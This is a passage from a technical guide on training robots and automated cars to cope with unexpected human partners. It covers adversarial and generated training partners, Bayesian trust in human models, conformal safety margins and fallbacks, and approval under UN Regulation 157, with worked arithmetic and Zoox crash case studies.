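An adversary can also make learning impossible. If she blocks the serving counter all game, the robot gets the same score whatever it does. Partners can be too difficult without being hostile. When Kang and colleagues blocked all states with equal probability, including those needed for cooking, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. Laidlaw and Dragan describe the same problem for groups of partners, which need enough variety to resemble real people but not so much that cooperation becomes impossible.

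Training against adversaries is therefore most useful when the robot could have avoided the failures they cause, when they make up a minority of its training, and when the designer also tests the trained robot with ordinary partners.

### Record more people or generate more variety?

The argument for recordings is strongest where people share a convention that can't be worked out from the task alone. For example, the physics of a junction doesn't determine which car should wait. A designer could simulate many kinds of driver without learning which kind is common, but half an hour of recordings contains plenty of examples of the common kind. Recordings also show how slowly, cautiously or inefficiently people act, which a simulated partner trained for reward won't reproduce by itself.

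Supporters of generated variety can reply that recordings are weakest where the robot needs help, because they contain few rare events and show people dealing with other people, not with the robot. The drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' recordings were experts driving Waymo's own cars, who probably cut in less than most drivers. In the kitchen, a clone fitted to one layout is of little use in another, so Carroll and colleagues had to collect separate games for each. The robot trained in many generated kitchens needed no human games and still worked well with people in two layouts it had never seen.

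The recent user studies don't settle the question, because neither lists a robot trained with a clone of human players for comparison. Including such a robot in the study with 73 people would have shown how much recordings from those two kitchens help. A robot trained with generated partners and then anchored to a few human games would be an even more useful comparison.

For driving, the results support training on a small set of recordings, followed by a lot of simulated practice. Self-play without human data already had an at-fault rate close to that of imitation with 52 days of data, so most of the skill came from practice. Adding the first half hour of recordings made a large difference, but the next 29 hours made no difference that the test could detect. That test used ordinary traffic, so it can't show whether more recordings would help with rare behaviour. If they would, designers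 should look for recordings of near misses and close lane changes, since another 30 hours of ordinary driving would contain few of these.

The case for generating variety first is stronger in kitchens, because people have fewer fixed conventions there and there is usually time to recover from a mistake. But a robot that will work in one kitchen with the same staff every day could learn a lot from watching them for a few hours.

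### Choosing a method

Developers can combine these methods. A highway car could learn by anchored self-play and spend some episodes on scripted or adversarial cut-ins. A kitchen robot could train with a group of partners and start some episodes from states recorded in human games, which takes little extra work if the recordings already exist.

| Method | When to choose it | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
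|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware model | The person faces a close choice between a safe and a risky option | Finding out her payoffs and probabilities | Long series of decisions; behaviour unrelated to risk |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Her goal is clear, but there are no recordings | Training a network that represents many policies | People who pursue another goal or act far from the optimum |
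| Group of partners with state blocking | The robot will work in one known place and has private conventions | Tuning the penalty and the number of blocked states | New places; conventions that only people have |
| Many partners in many places | Nobody knows in advance where the robot will work | Billions of training steps for each agent | Behaviour that none of the simulated partners shows |
| Self-play with a small anchor | People share strong conventions, as on the road | Half an hour to three hours of recordings and a fast simulator | Rare events such as close cut-ins |
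| Self-play with a large reference model | Such a model already exists, or the aim is realistic traffic for other robots | Running the large model throughout training | Errors in the reference model; rare manoeuvres |
| Adversarial partners | Tests have found failures that a better robot could avoid | A new search after each repair, and checks for timidity | How often the failures would happen with people |

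## Detecting an unexpected person while the robot is running

However varied its training partners were, a robot will sometimes meet a person who behaves like none of them. It can often detect this by comparing what the person does with the probabilities its human model gave to each possible next action. If she keeps doing things that the model gave a low probability, the model probably doesn't fit her, and the robot should be more careful or try another way of working with her.

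### Updating trust in the human model

Suppose a car is driving slightly ahead of the robot in the next lane. Once a second, the robot checks whether that car is drifting sideways towards it. The robot has two models of the driver. The trusted model comes from ordinary traffic and gives a drift a probability of 0.02. The uninformative model gives it 0.5, which amounts to saying that anything could happen. The robot starts out 95% sure that the trusted model fits, so the chance of a drift is

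$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.044.$$

When the car then drifts, trust in the model falls from 0.95 to $0.95 \times 0.02 / 0.044 \approx 0.43$ by Bayes' rule. The table shows the effect of a second drift.

| | Trust in the model | Predicted chance of a drift at the next check |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| After one drift | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| After two drifts | 0.03 | 0.49 |

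The 0.49 means that the robot can no longer predict whether the driver will change lanes and should leave room for both possibilities. If she then drives normally, each check without a drift multiplies the odds in favour of the trusted model by $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. Trust is back above 50% after six such checks and above 95% after ten.

The same arithmetic makes the robot's trust fall too slowly after a long calm stretch. After 100 uneventful checks, it would take 22 drifts in a row to bring trust below 0.5. The usual remedy is to give older evidence less weight. If the robot replaces its trust after every check with 90% of the current value plus 10% of the original 0.95, two drifts bring it down to 0.16, even after hours of calm.

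Readings taken a tenth of a second apart come from the same movement, so checking ten times a second would not provide ten times the evidence. The robot would count a 0.3-second wobble as three drifts. But checking once a second is too slow for a sudden lane change, since a car moving sideways at 2 m/s is in the robot's way after 0.8 seconds. Tracking how far to trust its model of the driver therefore helps the robot mainly with drivers who show some sign before they act unexpectedly. It still has to brake promptly for the others.

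A robot also can't tell from its trust in the human model that it is itself in an unfamiliar situation. When a few plates on the counters stopped the Overcooked robots, their partner could have been behaving exactly as predicted.

### Estimating confidence on a finer scale

The drone planner from Fisac and colleagues works in the same way but considers about ten levels of confidence. Each is a value of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. After observing her action $u$ in state $x$, the robot updates its belief $b$ in each value:

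$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x; \beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

If the person acts as the model predicts, the belief shifts towards high values of $\beta$, and the predictions concentrate on a narrow path. If she doesn't, it shifts towards low values, and the predictions spread out over the room. Old observations slowly lose influence here too.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying past each one. They compared the adaptive drone with two whose confidence was fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from them than either fixed drone and still arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the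 model, the three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The people in these recordings could not react to the drone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person and the drone both adjust.

The drone accepted plans with up to a 1% chance of collision, but it estimated that chance from only the most dangerous moment of the flight. If the chance is 0.8% at each of five moments, the estimate is 0.8%, while the true figure could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

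A robot can also estimate the person's goal and its own confidence together, which helps in the earlier example of the cook who steps aside. That robot considered only two goals, the onion and a plate, so after she took two steps towards the plates it was 99.9% sure that she wanted one. It could instead start with a 90% belief that she wants the onion, 5% that she wants a plate and 5% that neither goal explains her movements, in which case each direction is equally likely. After the same two steps, its belief in the plate is 80%. If she then takes one step back towards the onion, its belief in "neither" rises to 94%, so it stops acting on the wrong guess that she wants a plate, although it still doesn't know what she is doing.

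Modern driving predictors are neural networks that have no confidence parameter $\beta$. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds one to a network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma/\beta$, so the prediction is unchanged at $\beta = 1$ and the curve is twice as wide at $\beta = 0.25$. The robot starts by giving a low and a high value of $\beta$ equal probability, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and uses the weighted average of the two values. In the paper's example, an oncoming driver makes an unexpected U-turn. Without the confidence estimate, the robot car recognises her intention too late and the cars crash. With it, the robot car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line.

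### Which movements to guard against

Lower trust in the human model doesn't by itself change what a trained policy does. The network learned its responses from the old model, and most policies have no input for a revised prediction. Designers therefore often add a safety monitor, a separate program that takes over the controls when a collision could become unavoidable. The monitor can work with any policy, but it has to assume something about what the person might do.

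The most cautious assumption is that the person might do anything physically possible. Her reachable set is all the places she could get to within a given time. If a driver's acceleration can be between −8 and 2 m/s², her possible positions cover a 20-metre stretch of road after two seconds and 45 metres after three. If the robot considers only accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s², the stretches are 4 and 9 metres.

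A robot that only avoids this set ignores its own ability to react. A more precise method works backwards from the collision and finds every situation in which the robot could not avoid it if the person made the worst possible moves. The assumption about her behavior still matters a great deal. For example, the reference robot from the lane-change tests drives at 30 m/s, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². A car at 25 m/s appears in front of it.

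| What the other driver might do | Gap the robot needs |
|---|---|
| Hold her speed | 5.6 m |
| Brake at up to 2 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 88 m |

A robot that insisted on 88 metres would treat nearly every car ahead of it in the next lane as an emergency.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that adjusts its assumption about the other driver during the drive. Its human model includes drivers who make room for the robot and drivers who expect the robot to make room for them. The safety monitor ignores movements that are very unlikely under this model. When a driver's behavior stops fitting the model, the robot's confidence in the model drops, more movements count as likely, and the monitor returns to guarding against almost any movement the driver could make.

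They simulated 20 highway interactions with each of three kinds of driver. The figures are override rates, which measure how often the monitor took control from the planner.

| Simulated driver | Monitor guards against every movement | Monitor guards against likely movements |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot, as if distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

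With drivers who fit the model, the adaptive monitor intervened about a third as often as the worst-case monitor. With the distracted driver, it was nearly as cautious as the worst-case monitor, as intended. Neither monitor had a collision, but 20 interactions without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. In a roundabout, a version without the confidence estimate, which always treated its human model as accurate, collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions.

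Another of their experiments shows that monitoring can't make up for a poor model of people. They kept the confidence estimate but used a model in which drivers never respond to the robot. In real interactions drivers kept responding, so confidence in the model stayed low and the override rate was 24.7, compared with 4.7 for the full method. The robot was safe but did no better than if it had guarded against every movement.

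### Margins calibrated on data

"Sufficiently likely" depends on the human model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction sets the margin from the model's past errors instead. Suppose a designer has predicted where 99 drivers would be one second later and measured how far off each prediction was. The 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres. If the robot leaves 0.8 metres around its next prediction, the next driver will be inside that margin with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with $n$ recorded errors $E_1, \dots, E_n$,

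$$P\left(E_{n+1} \le E_{(k)}\right) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest error and $\alpha$ is the failure rate that the designer accepts. The predictor can be any neural network, and a bad one only makes the margin wider.

The guarantee requires the old and new drivers to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This fails when people change their behavior. If drivers learn that the robot always yields and start cutting in, the errors in predicting them no longer come from the distribution that the designer measured. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $\delta$, the guarantee drops to $1 - \alpha - \delta$. A distance of 0.2 lowers a 95% guarantee to 75%, and the designer can't know $\delta$ without new recordings.

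Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over drivers. If one driver in 20 cuts in without warning, the margin may fail for all of those drivers and still satisfy the guarantee.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply a related method to a robot walking among pedestrians. Conformal prediction limits how often errors exceed the margin, while conformal risk control limits the average size of a loss. Their loss $L(\lambda)$ is the amount by which the error in a predicted safety value exceeds the margin $\lambda$. They choose the smallest margin that satisfies

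$$\frac{1}{n_w + 1}\left(\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n_w$ is the sum of the weights $w_i$, and later time steps get more weight. The result is $\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ again measures how far the data depart from exchangeability.

Turning a limit on the average loss into a limit on the probability of a dangerous error requires an additional margin of $(\alpha+\delta)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the acceptable probability. When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.01, the margin is 1 if $\delta$ is zero and 6 if $\delta$ is 0.05, so a small departure from the assumption can make the guarantee useless in practice. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so a 99% guarantee per step allows up to an 80% chance of at least one violation over an 80-step episode.

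While the robot is running, a small network chooses the margin from the current scene. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% target because this network makes errors, and that the method performs worse when people behave differently from those in the data. Their pedestrian recordings also contain no robots.

Some newer conformal methods recalibrate while the robot is running, widening the margin after each miss. This controls the long-run error rate even if people's behavior changes, but the first miss could still be a collision.

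### A stubborn partner and an adversarial one

A wrong model of people can do the most harm when a robot expects them to make room for it. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) tried to make this behaviour safe with a method called SLIDE. In their simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of four objects on a table, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person prefers a different kind of object from the one the robot reaches for, so the robot can get her to take a mug by reaching for a bottle.

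A neural network predicts the person's movements from what the robot plans to do. During training, the robot plays against an opponent that tries to cause a collision but can use only movements that are likely according to the network. The robot therefore learns to influence the person only when it can still avoid a collision. The researchers then tested the finished policy with people unlike those in the network's data, in 1,000 trials each.

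| Simulated person | Collisions | Robot reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her goal in response to the robot, as in training | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Stubborn: never changes her goal | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial: goes for whatever the robot seems to want | 3.8% | 96.2% |

The policy still worked well with the stubborn person. In one trial, the robot reached for a bottle to make her switch, detected that she wasn't switching, backed off and took the other bottle. Pandya and colleagues think this works because her movements were still among those the network predicted as possible. The adversarial person sometimes did the opposite of what the network predicted, and collisions doubled from 19 to 38, which is probably not due to chance.

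They suggest switching to a worst-case policy when predictions go wrong, but didn't test switching. The worst-case policy had a 1.4% collision rate with the ordinary person and took 2.6 seconds per trial instead of 1.9. They don't report its results with the adversarial person, so it is unclear how much switching would help.

### Adapting to a new partner

Acting cautiously prevents collisions, but it doesn't help a robot in a shared kitchen get the soup served. If the robot notices that the cook it works with always leaves the serving to her partner, the robot should start serving.

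*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) presents a robot for Overcooked that tries to recognise its partner's strategy during the game. The method, TALENTS, starts with recorded games from a population of trained partners. A network compresses their behaviour into short lists of numbers, and a clustering program sorts these into a few typical strategies. The robot then trains with partners generated from each cluster and is told which cluster each partner belongs to.

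With a new partner, the robot has to work this out. Every cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and at each step the robot observes the partner's action and updates the weights:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p_c(\text{action})^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{a}{K}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that cluster $c$ assigns to the action, $\eta$ is a learning rate, $K$ is the number of clusters and $a$ is a small constant. With $\eta = 1$, the left-hand formula is Bayes' rule. The right-hand formula keeps every weight above zero, so the robot can adapt quickly when the partner changes strategy. In a test that swapped the partner halfway through the game, a version without this step failed to detect the new partner and scored lower in the second half.

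In one study, 119 people each played a four-minute round with each of three robots. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners, or with a robot trained on the population directly. Participants also trusted TALENTS more than the robot trained on the population. All the robots were slowed to human speed, because people take only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten.

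The robot can adapt fully only to partners who behave much like those in its training data. The weights on the clusters always add up to one, so a partner who resembles none of the clusters still gets assigned to the nearest one. According to the paper, a mathematical bound limits how badly the robot does with such a partner. But the loss in the algorithm measures only how well a cluster predicts the partner's actions, not how many soups the pair serves. Designers could add a cluster that gives every action equal probability, like the uninformative model of the driver, and have the robot fall back on simple, careful behaviour when that cluster has the highest weight.

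TALENTS also did poorly in Forced Coordination, where it scored between 34 and 57 points with held-out simulated partners, depending on the training population. The robot trained directly on the same population scored between 50 and 79. The paper suggests that many of the generated partners were too unskilled for TALENTS to earn much reward with them in training.

Other robots adapt from one meeting to the next. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, predicts how a person will change her strategy after seeing what the robot did last time. They derived a lower bound on its reward with new partners, but the bound covers only partners from the same distribution as the earlier ones. To test it with other partners, they asked people online how they would evade the robot in a pursuit game, then programmed partners to use four of the answers. The robot's reward dropped at first, then recovered over 1,000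 rounds of further learning. A kitchen robot could meet the same cook that many times, but a car usually meets each driver only once.

### False alarms and frozen robots

Every method that detects unexpected people will sometimes flag ordinary ones. Suppose the robot checks the driver in the next lane once a second, and its model of her is exactly right: she drifts at 2% of checks, each independent of the others. In an hour of driving beside her, the robot will record about 72 drifts and about 1.4 cases of two in a row. With four cars nearby, that makes nearly six double drifts an hour, all false alarms. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to about one false alarm per car every 35 hours, but takes another second, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 30 metres.

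Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. Gonzales and colleagues compared a robot with no margin for prediction errors, one with a fixed margin and one with a margin that adapts to the scene.

| Margin | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

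When one person approached head-on, the robot with the fixed margin never collided but rarely got past her in the eight seconds allowed. In the crowd, it failed to reach its goal in two-thirds of runs and still collided three times as often as the adaptive robot. It may have collided more because a robot that hesitates in a crowd stays in people's way for longer. Researchers should therefore never report a collision rate of zero without the share of tasks the robot finished.

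People accept more risk than these monitors allow. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded interactions between drivers, and even their adaptive monitor classified some of the interactions as unsafe. A robot car that followed this monitor would drive more cautiously than the people around it, who might learn to take advantage of its caution.

### What to fall back on

Stopping is often acceptable for a robot arm in a kitchen, but on a highway it can cause a crash. Suppose a robot car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56 metres. A driver 30 metres behind at the same speed reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². She needs 105 metres to stop but has only 86, so she hits the robot car. If the robot car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below 24 metres. Even then, a car stopped in a live lane remains a danger to drivers who arrive later.

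Slowing down a little is much less disruptive than braking hard, and it can still make a cut-in much safer. If the robot is 5 m/s faster than the car beside it and eases off at 1 m/s² for two seconds, the difference falls to 3 m/s, and the gap it would need after a cut-in shrinks from 5.6 to 2.6 metres. If the alarm was false, the robot has lost 2 metres and has to speed up again. So it can ease off on weak evidence, but it should brake hard only when a car is entering its lane.

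| Situation | Car | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| One unexpected movement | Stop accelerating and don't pull alongside | Keep working, but leave the spot she is moving towards |
| Several, so trust is low | Open a gap with mild braking, after checking the car behind | Move the arm out of the shared area and choose a job elsewhere |
| She is already in the way | Brake as hard as necessary, or move into a lane that is clearly empty | Pull back, keeping anything hot or sharp away from her |
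| Trust stays low | Drop back until she is well ahead, or leave the road if the robot can't drive safely | Do the jobs that don't depend on her, and ask what she wants |

The kitchen robot should usually move away rather than freeze, since the waste-sorting policy that had learned to stop in place often hit its partner. It also needs somewhere to put down what it is holding, because backing away with a pan of hot oil may be more dangerous than holding still for a moment and then setting the pan down.

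Both robots need a rule for returning to normal. If the car resumes as soon as trust passes 50%, a driver who drifts every few seconds will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. It's better to require more trust for resuming than for easing off, for example 95% instead of 50%. After a double drift, the car would then resume after ten quiet checks instead of six.

A fallback also takes the robot into new situations. A car that has dropped back has a different driver behind it, and an arm that has left an onion halfway to the pot may be in a state that never occurred in training. Designers should therefore start some training episodes in the middle of a fallback, and test the fallback with a driver following closely and with a cook who steps into the space the arm is backing into.

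## Deciding whether a robot is ready to work among people

Someone has to approve the robot for release, usually based on results from the team that trained it. The approver needs to know what the robot assumes about people, whether the tests support the team's claims about its failure rate, and what would make the company withdraw it later.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

No robot can prepare for everything a person could physically do. In the lane-change example, a car that guarded against the hardest possible braking would need the 88-metre gap calculated earlier. Rules for automated cars usually require them to handle only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour.

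The engineering organisation IEEE has a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of scenarios (IEEE, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian near the road, who could jump in front of the car at any moment, although an experienced driver wouldn't normally expect it. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a scene develops and check the choice. IEEE notes that following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

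Foreseeable actions should include some rare ones. A close cut-in may happen only once in 10,000 interactions, but most experienced drivers have seen one. For each assumption, the approver should ask where the number came from, how often people break the assumption, and what happens when they do. The kitchen robot can assume that its partner will fetch the onion, because a mistake only delays the soup, but assuming that she won't reach under a hot pan requires much stronger evidence.

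### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) quantifies such assumptions. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

For cut-ins, the rule uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the speed difference $v_{\text{rel}}$. The automated car must avoid contact if

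$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

with speeds in metres per second and times in seconds. This is the time needed by a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Multiplying both sides by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the gap. The last column of the table shows what a car needs if it can brake only at 4 m/s², even with no delay at all.

| Speed difference | The car must avoid contact at gaps above | Gap needed when braking at 4 m/s² |
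|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.8 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.8 m | 12.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 24.0 m | 28.1 m |

A car with this braking limit can't meet the rule by braking alone if the speed difference is still above about 8.4 m/s at the rule's measurement point. The self-play policies from Sisask and colleagues have this limit, so more training alone would not help them.

The rule measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. It applies only if that car keeps a steady speed below the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With the lane and car widths used in the lane-change tests, the tyre has to move about 1.1 metres to reach that point. This takes 1.1 seconds at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, which is long enough for the rule to apply, but only 0.55 seconds at 2 m/s, which is too short. The rule also doesn't cover a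 driver who cuts in and then brakes.

Outside those conditions, the general duty to avoid preventable collisions still applies. The regulation allows for some such collisions, but the system must not switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably. A release test limited to the cut-ins in the formula would therefore miss many of the surprises discussed so far. In 2025 the UN forum for vehicle rules also adopted limits on the automated car's own lane changes, which are summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

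### The regulation's careful drivers

An annex to Regulation 157 describes two simulated "competent and careful" human drivers to help decide which collisions are preventable. As with the reference robot in the lane-change tests, a collision counts as unpreventable if the simulated driver would also have crashed.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| When it reacts | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, and contact is less than 2 s away | The other car is moving towards its lane, and the gap is smaller than a calculated safe distance |
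| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Up to 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 25 m/s. The first driver sees no danger until the gap is below 10 metres. It then needs about 8.8 metres from the moment it notices the drift. The second driver wants enough room to stop comfortably even if the other car brakes at 7 m/s². Its safe distance is

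$$30 \times 0.75 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 7} + 2 \approx 92 \text{ m},$$

and with a further 2-metre margin it starts to brake gently at 94 metres.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* concludes that the first of these two driver models does not behave like a competent and careful driver, and that the second is overly careful. It recommends checking such models against near-crashes and making them respond to how urgent a situation is. Until someone improves them, the approver should ask for results against both. The second driver brakes earlier, so it will usually avoid a crash in more of the cut-ins, and fewer of the robot's crashes can then be excused as unavoidable.

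### Newer UN rules and the safety case

In June 2026 the UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, and each participating country decides how to adopt it. The other, draft UN Regulation 185, is still open to objections. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

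According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to write a safety case instead of meeting numerical performance limits. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also describe the conditions the vehicle is meant for, including the other road users, and show that their simulations are credible. Regulators can ask for more tests. The draft UN regulation also relies more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

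Anyone can check fixed limits, but a team can train a policy on exactly the cut-ins in the formula, and the policy may learn little about others. A safety case can cover behaviour that no formula mentions, if the assessor notices what the manufacturer left out. The standard of a careful driver is also open to interpretation. A British proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level of safety, and would accept more than one approach.

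The safety case for a robot trained in simulation should include the assumptions about human behavior that the designers wrote down before training. If the simulated drivers never change lanes without warning, the safety case has to include other evidence that the robot can handle a driver who does.

### A person who walks up to a robot arm

Robot safety standards are based on the person's body and mostly don't take into account what she wants. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows to a safe speed or stops before a person walking towards it can reach it.

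Suppose a cook walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect her and another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. She covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm covers 0.25, so the system has to detect her at least 0.89 metres away, plus an allowance for her outstretched hand and for sensor errors. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 0.36 metres, plus the same allowance.

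This protection still works if the policy guesses wrong about which ingredient she wants. But cooks at the same counter often stand less than 0.89 metres apart, so a fast arm would keep stopping. Another method in the standard, power and force limiting, allows contact too gentle to injure her. That makes close work possible with a wooden spoon, but not with a knife or a pan of hot oil. The approver should therefore check the distance and force limits for each object the robot may carry.

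### How much a clean test record supports

A human behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 interactions has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but it will appear about 100 times in a million interactions after release.

Suppose a robot passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

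$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million interactions. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. With one failure in $n$ tests, the limit rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and with two it rises to about $6.3/n$.

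The limit on the failure rate applies only to the partners used in the tests. If a robot plays 300,000 games with one clone without failing, that shows only that it rarely fails with that clone. More games would lower the limit but would give no evidence about how the robot performs with people who act differently.

Tests with the same person are also not independent. If 60 people each complete 50 tests without a failure, $3/n$ gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the robot fails only with people who have a particular habit, such as reaching across its arm, the study has only 60 chances to find such a person, and up to 4.9% of people could have the habit. For this kind of failure, testing 3,000 people once each would be far more informative than testing 60 people 50 times each.

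The team can measure how often a rare event happens separately from how well the robot handles it. If a close cut-in occurs once in 10,000 interactions and the robot passes 300 independent scripted cut-ins, its failure rate in cut-ins is below about 1%. Crashes from cut-ins should then occur less than once in a million interactions. Without scripted tests, the team would need about three million interactions without a crash to support the same claim.

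The frequency of cut-ins is itself an estimate. If it comes from four cut-ins in 40,000 recorded interactions, the upper limit on that frequency is 2.3 in 10,000, and the combined limit becomes 2.3 crashes per million interactions. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined limit may be as low as 90%. The team must also weight the results if the scripted cut-ins don't have the same mixture of gaps and speeds as real ones, as in a test grid with equal numbers of easy and hard cases.

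### Crashes after a wrong prediction

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox collided with a car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. The robotaxi had slowed down and steered right because it predicted that the car would proceed, but the driver stopped to let it pass (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox described the defect in a recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When a car edged out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stopped, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time.

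The robotaxi had planned for the other driver not to yield, but she did, without doing anything reckless. The robot that was 99.9% sure its partner wanted a plate had a similar defect. A car creeping out of a driveway could still go or stop, so a safer plan allows for both.

Zoox has also had the opposite problem. On 28 April 2024, a motorcycle moving between lanes in San Francisco quickly approached a Zoox test vehicle from behind. According to a chronology published by NHTSA, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the rear of the vehicle. NHTSA investigators later found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In March 2025, Zoox issued a recall over software that may have reacted too cautiously.

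Both cases show that a wrong prediction can contribute to a crash, but not whether Zoox trained its software with simulated drivers who always behaved as expected. A wrong prediction could also come from unrepresentative recordings, a hand-written rule or an error in tracking the other vehicle.

### Monitoring and retraining

A company may have to act quickly after a crash, as Zoox did after the one in Las Vegas. Zoox stopped all driverless operations at once. Two days later, it concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed driving in areas with lower speed limits. It began testing a software update on 11 April, verified it on 15 April and finished installing it on 17 April.

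Nine days is a short time for finding rare failures on the road, so most of the evidence that such a repair works has to come from simulation. The simulated driver needs to creep, stop, hesitate and start again, at speeds on both sides of the 40 mph limit. Otherwise the new version may handle only what the one driver in Las Vegas did.

The draft UN technical regulation would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. An April 2026 proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would add a duty to report critical incidents under Regulation 157. The authority that approved the vehicle would have 14 days to upload each report to a shared database.

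Collisions are too rare to be the only warning, so the company should also record how hard other drivers brake for the robot, how often it switches to a fallback, and how often people move out of its way or take over its job. These figures can show that people's habits are changing. If fewer drivers yield each month, a merging policy that was safe at release may no longer be safe.

The company should set the limits for pausing the robot before release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse bad results. Suppose the safety case claims at most one minor collision per 100,000 interactions. Over 200,000 interactions, the company should then expect at most two on average. If the claim is true, the chance of six or more is at most 1.7%, so six collisions would be a good reason to pause the robot. A single serious injury should also be enough to pause it.

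Recordings from the released robot also supply the missing data on how people act in the situations it creates. The company can use a new encounter like this:

1. Reproduce it in simulation, and check that the old policy fails there too.
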